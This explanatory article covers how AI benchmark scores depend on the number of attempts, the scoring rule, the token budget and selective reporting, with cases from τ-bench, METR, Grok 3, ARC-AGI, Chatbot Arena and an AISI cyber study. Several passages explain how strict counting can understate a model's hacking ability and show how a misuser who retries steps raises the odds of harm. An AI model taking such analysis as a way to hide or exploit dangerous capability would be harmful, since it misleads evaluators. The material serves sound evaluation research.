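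The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on worked examples, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, far larger than the others discussed here. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. Part of the early rise may only reflect better answer formatting, because a base model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong for putting the answer in the wrong place. When Chen and colleagues, in their overtraining study, accepted a correct answer in any box, their base model's scores rose on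 every benchmark.

Distillation still looks different from RL. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, gave models 224 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, spread over rewordings, translations and versions with altered numbers. Distillation raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once from 47% to 77%. Qwen's released version, which had further distillation, reached 90%. The one RL model in the study did no better at large k than a distilled model from the same family.

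Yang's paper re-examines whether the published crossings are real. The same attempts produce every point on a pass@k curve, so the errors at neighbouring points are correlated, and separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead puts a 95% confidence band around the entire curve of differences between the two. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below it at a larger one.

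Yang retested nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four appeared to fall behind their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one reversal passed the stricter test, and it no longer passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the test often fails to detect small losses. Yang estimates that one comparison, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss.

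The limit on response length affected whether the curves crossed. Yang compared DeepScaleR, an RL model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. The curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts and DeepScaleR on 12.2%, and nearly all of those attempts counted as failures.

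With the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL both started ahead of their base model and fell behind it as k grew. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 points ahead at k = 1 to 2.0 points behind at k = 128. The results did not support a loss for two larger models, with 7 billion parameters. Yang also trained four small RL models and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, but at 4,096 they trailed by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, and only one of the crossings met the stricter test. A model trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

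These losses come from a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems on 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. ProRL lost 33 of the 1,060 problems, and without them, the curves no longer cross. At the largest k this must be true, because they are exactly the problems that only the base model solved. On these problems, more than half of the RL models' attempts at a given problem ended in the same wrong answer. On nine such problems from an earlier test, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time, even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

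### What a crossing means

RL can extend the set of problems that a model solves within a few hundred attempts, and some crossings are not due to lucky guesses, so neither side's strongest claim from 2025 has held up. For small models and standard training, the evidence suggests that RL greatly improves reliability but loses a few percent of problems. It is much less clear whether this is also true of the largest models.

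If a base model overtakes an RL model at k = 200, it solves more of that benchmark with 200 attempts per problem, under the token limit and judge used. The RL model may still have learned to solve problems that the base model almost never solves, because a benchmark average shows only the net change. An RL model staying ahead also doesn't prove that it has a wholly new ability, because a base model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of around 1% on it.

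More attempts would lower that figure but never bring it to zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would write a correct solution to any problem that has one. Whether RL takes a model "beyond" its base model can therefore be answered only for a stated number of attempts.

Which model to use depends on the number of attempts. The RL model is better for a single answer. With thousands of attempts and a reliable checker, the base model might do slightly better, and splitting the attempts between the two might do better still, since each solves some problems that the other misses.

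## Requiring every attempt to succeed: τ-bench, Humanity's First Exam and time horizons

Pass@k gives a model credit for a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Some users need a model that succeeds every time, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, in *τ-bench*. They contrast code generation, where extra attempts help to find a working program, with customer service, where the agent has to get each conversation right.

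τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow a written policy. Yao and colleagues designed each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. An attempt succeeds if the agent leaves the database in that state and tells the customer everything they needed to know. The instructions stay the same between attempts but the conversation varies, so pass^k measures whether the agent can handle the same request however the conversation goes.

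OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time. A shop could give those requests to the agent and leave the rest to staff.

### Calculating pass^k

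A model with a 90% single-attempt success rate on a task has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all of eight attempts and a 99.999999% chance (1 − 0.1^8) of succeeding on at least one. To succeed on all eight 90% of the time, it would need a single-attempt success rate of 98.7%.

The estimator is the pass@k formula with successes and failures swapped. If c of n attempts succeed, there are C(c, k) ways to select k attempts that are all successes, out of C(n, k) possible selections. For one task, therefore,

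pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. If fewer than k attempts succeed, the estimate is zero. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, it is 15/70, or 0.214.

The simpler method of raising c/n to the power k gives 0.316 for the same results. On average, this method overestimates pass^k, although it underestimates pass@k. For a model with a true success rate of 75% and eight attempts, the estimate averages 0.393, while the true pass^4 is 0.316. Using the simple method with few attempts will therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

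Passing all eight attempts is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. A model that fails a task 30% of the time will still pass eight attempts in a row about 6% of the time.

Strict scoring also changes which of the judge's mistakes matter most, from wrongly accepted answers, which inflate pass@k, to wrongly rejected ones, which lower pass^k. If a judge rejects 1% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent will have a pass^8 of 92%. Yao and colleagues guarded against faulty tasks by running each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking the tasks with low success rates. Their judge would also wrongly accept an agent that processed a return without getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

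### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Many τ-bench tasks were hard for GPT-4o even on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising.

The Google researchers wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising if a leading model failed it. They then wrote variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and kept only variants that some model had failed. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped the question and its variants if fewer than three people answered correctly.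 After an audit for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, 136 groups of four questions remained, or 544 questions in total.

Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six attempts at each question. Their main measure, "family pass^4", is the probability that a model gets four attempts at each of the four related questions right, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. These are the results for five of the models:

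| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) | All 16 (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on family pass^4. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and its family pass^4 score would be 67.4% if those refusals counted as correct.

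Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do (its ceiling) and hide what it can do every time (its floor). They measure the ceiling as the probability that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds, which was 100% for all of the top five models. They conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability.

That measure of the ceiling is so lenient that even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the table, scored 98.8%. A model that always solves three of the four related questions and never solves the fourth gets 100% for its ceiling and 0% for its floor, even though its results on each question never vary. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this case. Its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, and most of its errors come from about 11 questions that it nearly always got wrong, so running it again would not help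 with those. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

Still, the related questions support part of the argument. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one and solved the other three on every attempt. A model that correctly counts the objects in one picture but always miscounts those in a very similar one is unreliable, even if it is consistent on each picture. Repeating a single question would not reveal this, so a test of reliability needs variants of the question as well as repeated attempts.

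The researchers selected questions that models had failed, so the 86% does not mean that leading models are unreliable on 14% of everyday tasks. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody tested people on repeated attempts. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores, although the models' scores also cover the variants. If people's mistakes were independent slips, they would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time.

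### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Evaluators can also demand reliability by raising the success rate required on a single attempt. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does this for software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

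METR typically runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length. It then reads both horizons off the same curve. If t is the length of a task, H is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^b

At 80%, the left side is 4, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). For OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix the curve, and the other rows in this table follow from it:

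| Success rate required | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 34 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The figures for 10% and 99% are extrapolations and may be far off, but they show how much the choice of cutoff matters. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

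The curve's shape is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI models than shorter ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

Time horizons have grown a lot since GPT-5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The first is about fourteen times the second, compared with about five times for GPT-5. METR now warns that the tasks behind these estimates cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

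These numbers have wide margins of error. In March, after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that differences between the people who timed the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the growth rate barely changed.

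Horizons on real work seem to be much shorter. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. One forecast gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, implying that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The comparison may exaggerate the gap between METR's tests and real work, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated, not measured. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, 1 hour 3 minutes, is still about five times OpenAI's figure.

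A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 could therefore complete about two-thirds of these tasks for a user who can retry and recognise a success, but only about a third for a user who needs every run to succeed.

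### Who needs every attempt to succeed

The single-attempt rate is the right measure for a programmer who gives an agent one task and cannot easily check the result. Jiang and colleagues point out that engineers do not run a coding agent fifty times and pick the best output. Pass^k is more useful when the same kind of task comes up repeatedly and nobody will check the results. A company whose agent handles a million conversations a year cannot expect them all to go well, and the single-attempt rate already gives the expected number of failures. Pass^k adds an estimate of how much of the work the company can safely leave to the agent.

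The value of k should depend on how the system will be used. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a 99% success rate per step gives an 82% chance of finishing it. A high pass^4 is weak evidence that a system can reliably finish such a job.

The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to use a model to cause harm. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If any failure ends the plan, perhaps because it alerts the police or uses up a scarce material, the chance of completing all ten steps is 35%. If the misuser can check each step and try it up to three times, the chance rises to 99%. Requiring every attempt to succeed is therefore suitable when any failure ends the plan, but it badly underestimates the danger when the misuser can easily check and retry.

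### Can a strict rule hide a dangerous ability?

Requiring every attempt to succeed can greatly understate a dangerous capability. Suppose a model breaks into each of a set of test systems on 10% of attempts. Its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, is one in a hundred million, which any report would round to zero, but its pass@8, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 57%. A developer that published only pass^8 would make the model seem unable to break in, even though it usually does so within eight tries.

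The strict rule can understate the risk from a released model because it doesn't account for how many people will use it. If a thousand people each make a single attempt with a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. One defence of the rule is that an unreliable model is of little use to a criminal who gets only one chance. That may be true of one criminal, but for harms where one success would be catastrophic, the likely number of attempts across all users matters as much as the success rate of each attempt.

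Low reliability may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning is good at turning occasional successes into regular ones, so a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten may need only more training to succeed on most. Evaluators would get no warning of this from a test that recorded the model as incapable.

Strict counting is still useful in testing for dangerous abilities when the concern is a long task that the model must do unattended and that one uncorrected mistake would ruin. However, a model that fails under strict counting may still have the ability.

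For safeguards, though, requiring every attempt to succeed is the cautious choice. If success means refusing a harmful request, pass^k is the probability that the model refuses all k times, and ASR@k is one minus that probability.

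## Reporting the best result: the Grok 3 chart and Chatbot Arena

An AI company usually launches a model with a chart comparing its scores with those of competing models. The company decides how to count its own model's attempts and often copies the other scores from published results. It can make its model look better by reporting scores based on many attempts at each question while showing single-attempt scores for the others. It can also test many versions of the model and publish only the best score.

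### Majority voting in the Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on that year's AIME. The headline figure in the launch post, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), was 93.3%. This was a majority vote of 64 attempts (cons@64). For OpenAI's o3-mini, at its "high" reasoning setting, xAI showed a single-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives these figures:

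| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Majority vote of 64 (cons@64) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

With one attempt each, OpenAI's o3-mini beat both Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini. The two xAI models came out ahead only when xAI compared their majority votes over 64 attempts with o3-mini's single attempts. Voting also changed which xAI model scored higher, since Grok 3 mini led Grok 3 on one attempt but trailed it on 64.

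An OpenAI employee complained about the comparison on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was only doing what OpenAI had done. OpenAI had published majority votes when it launched its o1 model. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, solid bars show single-attempt scores and shaded areas above them show majority votes over 64 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with the majority vote, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts.

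Data Phoenix points out that in a later chart, OpenAI gave the 64 votes to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini (high) could beat it with a single attempt. xAI had given the 64 votes to its new model. When a new model wins with fewer attempts, as in OpenAI's chart, the scores understate its lead.

xAI labelled the majority votes and published the single-attempt scores too, so this was not selective reporting in the strict sense. But the chart did not support the claim that Grok 3 was better at the AIME than o3-mini (high). To support it, xAI would have needed a majority vote for o3-mini as well. Voting had raised o1's score by 9 points on the previous year's AIME, and a smaller gain than that would have put o3-mini level with Grok 3.

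Scores reported without the amount of computation used are a worse problem. *Grok 3 Scales Up* lists Grok 3 at 85% and o3-mini at 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but notes that xAI's models used a large, unspecified amount of computation. Readers cannot tell how much of the five-point lead came from the extra computation.

xAI's later model, Grok 4, kept its lead under a fairer comparison. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on that test of academic knowledge by itself, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that runs several agents on each problem. The best competitor scored 26.9% with tools. Grok 4 led by about 12 points when both models had tools, and using its multi-agent score made the lead look larger, at 17.5 points.

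### Six samples or 1,024: o3 on ARC-AGI

Two months before the Grok 3 dispute, OpenAI announced a result that depended on far more attempts. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI chose both sample sizes.

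The extra samples roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but used about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize later estimated that the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 to pay a person. ARC Prize published the number of samples, tokens and cost beside each score. It accepted only the six-sample result for its public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit on computing costs. This was much better disclosure than a score alone, although ARC Prize did not explain how OpenAI's system turned 1,024 samples into an answer.

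The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available, and it scored much lower than the earlier 87.5%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

At the high setting, o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as failures, as ARC Prize did for seven puzzles at the medium setting, would have lowered the score to about 30%. Reporting only completed attempts can therefore inflate a score as much as deliberately choosing the best ones.

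### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The Grok 3 launch post also advertised a score of 1402 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. An early version of Grok 3 had competed there under the codename "chocolate". Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, described the site as one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and said that billions of dollars of investment are now judged partly on its scores.

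The site calculates scores from these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

It then converts strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how companies used Chatbot Arena before launching their models. Singh, Nan and several of their co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They combined records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find private tests, they also collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025, and attributed anonymous models to companies partly by asking the models who had made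 them.

Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they tested privately, so they could release the best one and discard the rest. Singh and colleagues could not measure how much Meta had gained, because they could not see the private scores.

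Another problem with the Llama 4 launch was that Meta had customised its entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. The site's operators wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the site. Even an accurate score for the customised version would have misled people about the model they could download.

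### How much luck adds to the best score

Choosing the version with the highest score inflates the reported result even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, and the highest one usually has an error in its favor.

Suppose Meta's 27 versions were all equally good and the site measured each with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, any one version has a 15.9% chance of scoring at least 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

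1 − (1 − 0.159)^27 ≈ 0.99

This is the pass@k formula again, with a lucky measurement in place of a correct answer. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be 20 points too high. The inflation grows quickly over the first few versions and slowly after that:

| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
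| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |
| 100 | 25.1 points |

A company whose versions were all 10 points worse than a competitor's model could therefore expect its best score to be about 10 points higher than the competitor's, if the competitor submitted only one version. The inflation is proportional to the standard error, so halving the inflation takes about four times as many votes.

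Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. If the site's margins of error, about 21 points either way, are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so a 17-point difference between identical models is unremarkable. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, a 38-point difference that is harder to attribute to luck alone.

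### The operators' reply

LMArena disputed several of these points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also objected that the scores of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best score benefits from that kind of error.

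LMArena's strongest objection was to the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a company testing up to 50 versions, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In its own simulation, LMArena found a gain of only about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is plausible, since the best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, and 11 points would imply a standard error of about 5.

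The two simulations measured different things. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the paper's simulation mixed real differences between versions with measurement error. The arithmetic supports this objection. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, a company would need measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the measurement error with 3,000 votes, so nearly all of the gain would come from finding a version that voters really preferred.

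Luck also contributes less to the best score when the versions really differ. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The version with the best measured score will be about 45 points above the average, of which about 36 points are real and 9 are luck.

The operators argue that part of a benchmark's job is to help companies find their best version, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable if votes on the site measure general quality well, but Singh and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Chatbot Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.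 LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result does not show that scores on the live site would rise as much.

Even if the real gains from testing multiple versions are legitimate, it is unfair if only some companies know they can do this. A leaderboard would then partly rank companies by how many versions they tested.

### Fresh votes

LMArena also argued that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. Votes cast after a company has chosen its version could not have influenced the choice, so a score based only on them has no selection bias. If the site pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to the share of old ones. A 20-point inflation after 2,000 votes would fall to 10 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 points after 18,000 new votes. But a score gets the most attention from journalists and investors when the model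 launches, which is when the inflation is greatest.

The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would label its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The site is now called Arena, and its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) go further. Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. A company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it. These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem and, given enough votes, with most of the inflation from luck.

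The rules do not adopt the main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any unreleased model. A newer version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows this. Leaderboard readers therefore still do not learn how many versions a company tried.

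### Training runs and expected best performance

Researchers faced the same problem in earlier work on programs that learn by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one such program to control a simulated robot. They repeated the training ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed enough to look like results from two different methods. They also noted that some papers averaged only the best few of many runs. Attack studies that report only the best of N attacks have the same problem.

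Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy in *Show Your Work*. Instead of one best score, researchers should report the best score they would expect for each possible number of tries. If a researcher has made B tries and sorted their scores from lowest, v_1, to highest, v_B, the expected best of n tries is the sum, over every i from 1 to B, of

v_i × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n]

The part in brackets is the probability that v_i is the highest of n scores drawn at random. If four training runs score 60, 62, 64 and 70, the expected best is 64 with one try and 66 with two. Reporting only the 70 would hide that the other three runs scored 64 or lower.

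This formula draws scores with replacement, so it has the same downward bias as the plug-in estimate of pass@k. Averaging the higher score over all six pairs of different runs gives 66.7 instead of 66. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula equals the plug-in estimate, and the version without replacement equals the selection formula.

In one of their examples, the better method for classifying film reviews depended on how many settings researchers tried. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected best score for up to ten settings, and a neural network did beyond that. A paper that reported only the best result of a long search would have recommended the neural network even to someone who could try only five settings.

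Expected best performance makes the number of tries visible, but it does not remove luck from the scores. Researchers still need to test the chosen version on data that wasn't used to choose it, for the same reason Arena needs fresh votes. The method also relies on researchers recording every try, which outsiders cannot check.

### When the number of versions is secret

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many secret versions it would take to make one model's published lead over another unconvincing. For a single version, a lead of about 1.64 standard errors is enough at the usual 5% level. The required lead increases with the number of versions, because the best of many is more likely to be far ahead by luck.

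The required lead also depends on how similar the versions are. Versions of one model tend to get the same benchmark questions right, so their errors are similar and each extra version is less likely to get a higher score by luck. In Yang and Chen's cases, 27 related versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, or roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. Outsiders do not know how similar the secret versions are, so the method gives a required lead for each assumed level of similarity. A given lead might be large enough for 17 versions if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, but not for 27.

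Similarity between models is easy to overestimate. In one family of five models, the correlation was about 0.90 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the score that determined their ranking. That score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, of about 14,000 and 1,300 questions. The smaller benchmark produced 91% of the random variation in the combined score, and the models agreed much less on its questions.

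They then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its developer had tested only one version. Of the few larger leads they examined, one would no longer be convincing if the developer had secretly tested three versions, while another, of about three standard errors, remained convincing under every correction they showed.

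Articles about benchmarks often give readers no margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 such articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Missing settings in the launches of 2026

Four companies launched models in the first week of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the models' scores on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, as 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores are not a reliable ranking because they come from different tests with only partly published settings.

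Google and Meta disclosed that they took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of figures from Anthropic's. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test is the same. The problem is that a company may search for the best settings for its own model, then compare the result with older scores that other models got at weaker settings.

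Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ greatly from one company's table to another's:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, Meta's figures for both models are about twice Anthropic's. Differences this large probably come from the benchmark version, tools, budget or scoring. The scaffold's rule for retries is also important. If the scaffold restarts a failed run and the company still calls the result a single attempt, the score is closer to pass@2 than to pass@1, and nobody outside the company can correct for it.

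Selecting the best published score can also favour competitors. In August 2026, xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6 used the best self-reported or publicly available scores for other companies' models, according to a footnote quoted in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*. Competitors had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. Taking the best of several published scores inflates the result, just as taking the best of several versions does, so xAI's rule probably made its own model look slightly worse by comparison.

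## Token budgets in cyber evaluations: the AISI and Irregular study

An attempt ends when the model finishes or the tester stops it. The stopping point matters most for agents, which can work on one task for hours. An agent trying to break into a computer system runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, and it could repeat this indefinitely. Testers therefore set a cutoff in tokens, hours, dollars or turns (a turn is usually one action and its result). If the agent reaches the cutoff before it succeeds, they score the attempt as a failure.

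The single-attempt success rate therefore depends on the cutoff. If a task takes at least 12 million tokens and the cutoff is 10 million, that rate is zero, and extra attempts can't raise pass@k above zero.

A tester can use one batch of long runs to estimate the success rate at any shorter cutoff by counting runs that had not finished by that cutoff as failures. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) draws its curves this way. The estimates are inexact when agents can see how many tokens they have left, as METR's can, because an agent that is running out may rush to submit something.

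### Ten to fifty times the usual budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, to measure how much the cutoff matters. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported the results in March 2026. Each organization used part of its own private set of cyber tasks to test models released before November 2025 and models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model cannot read 50 million tokens at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run to make room for more work.

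Low limits made some sense for older models, which often lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. In these tests, both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

That 8% probably represents few tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's set when it had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each, and 8% of 71 is about six. Luck may also play a part, because if a task's only success came at 30 million tokens, a sixth attempt might have succeeded with fewer.

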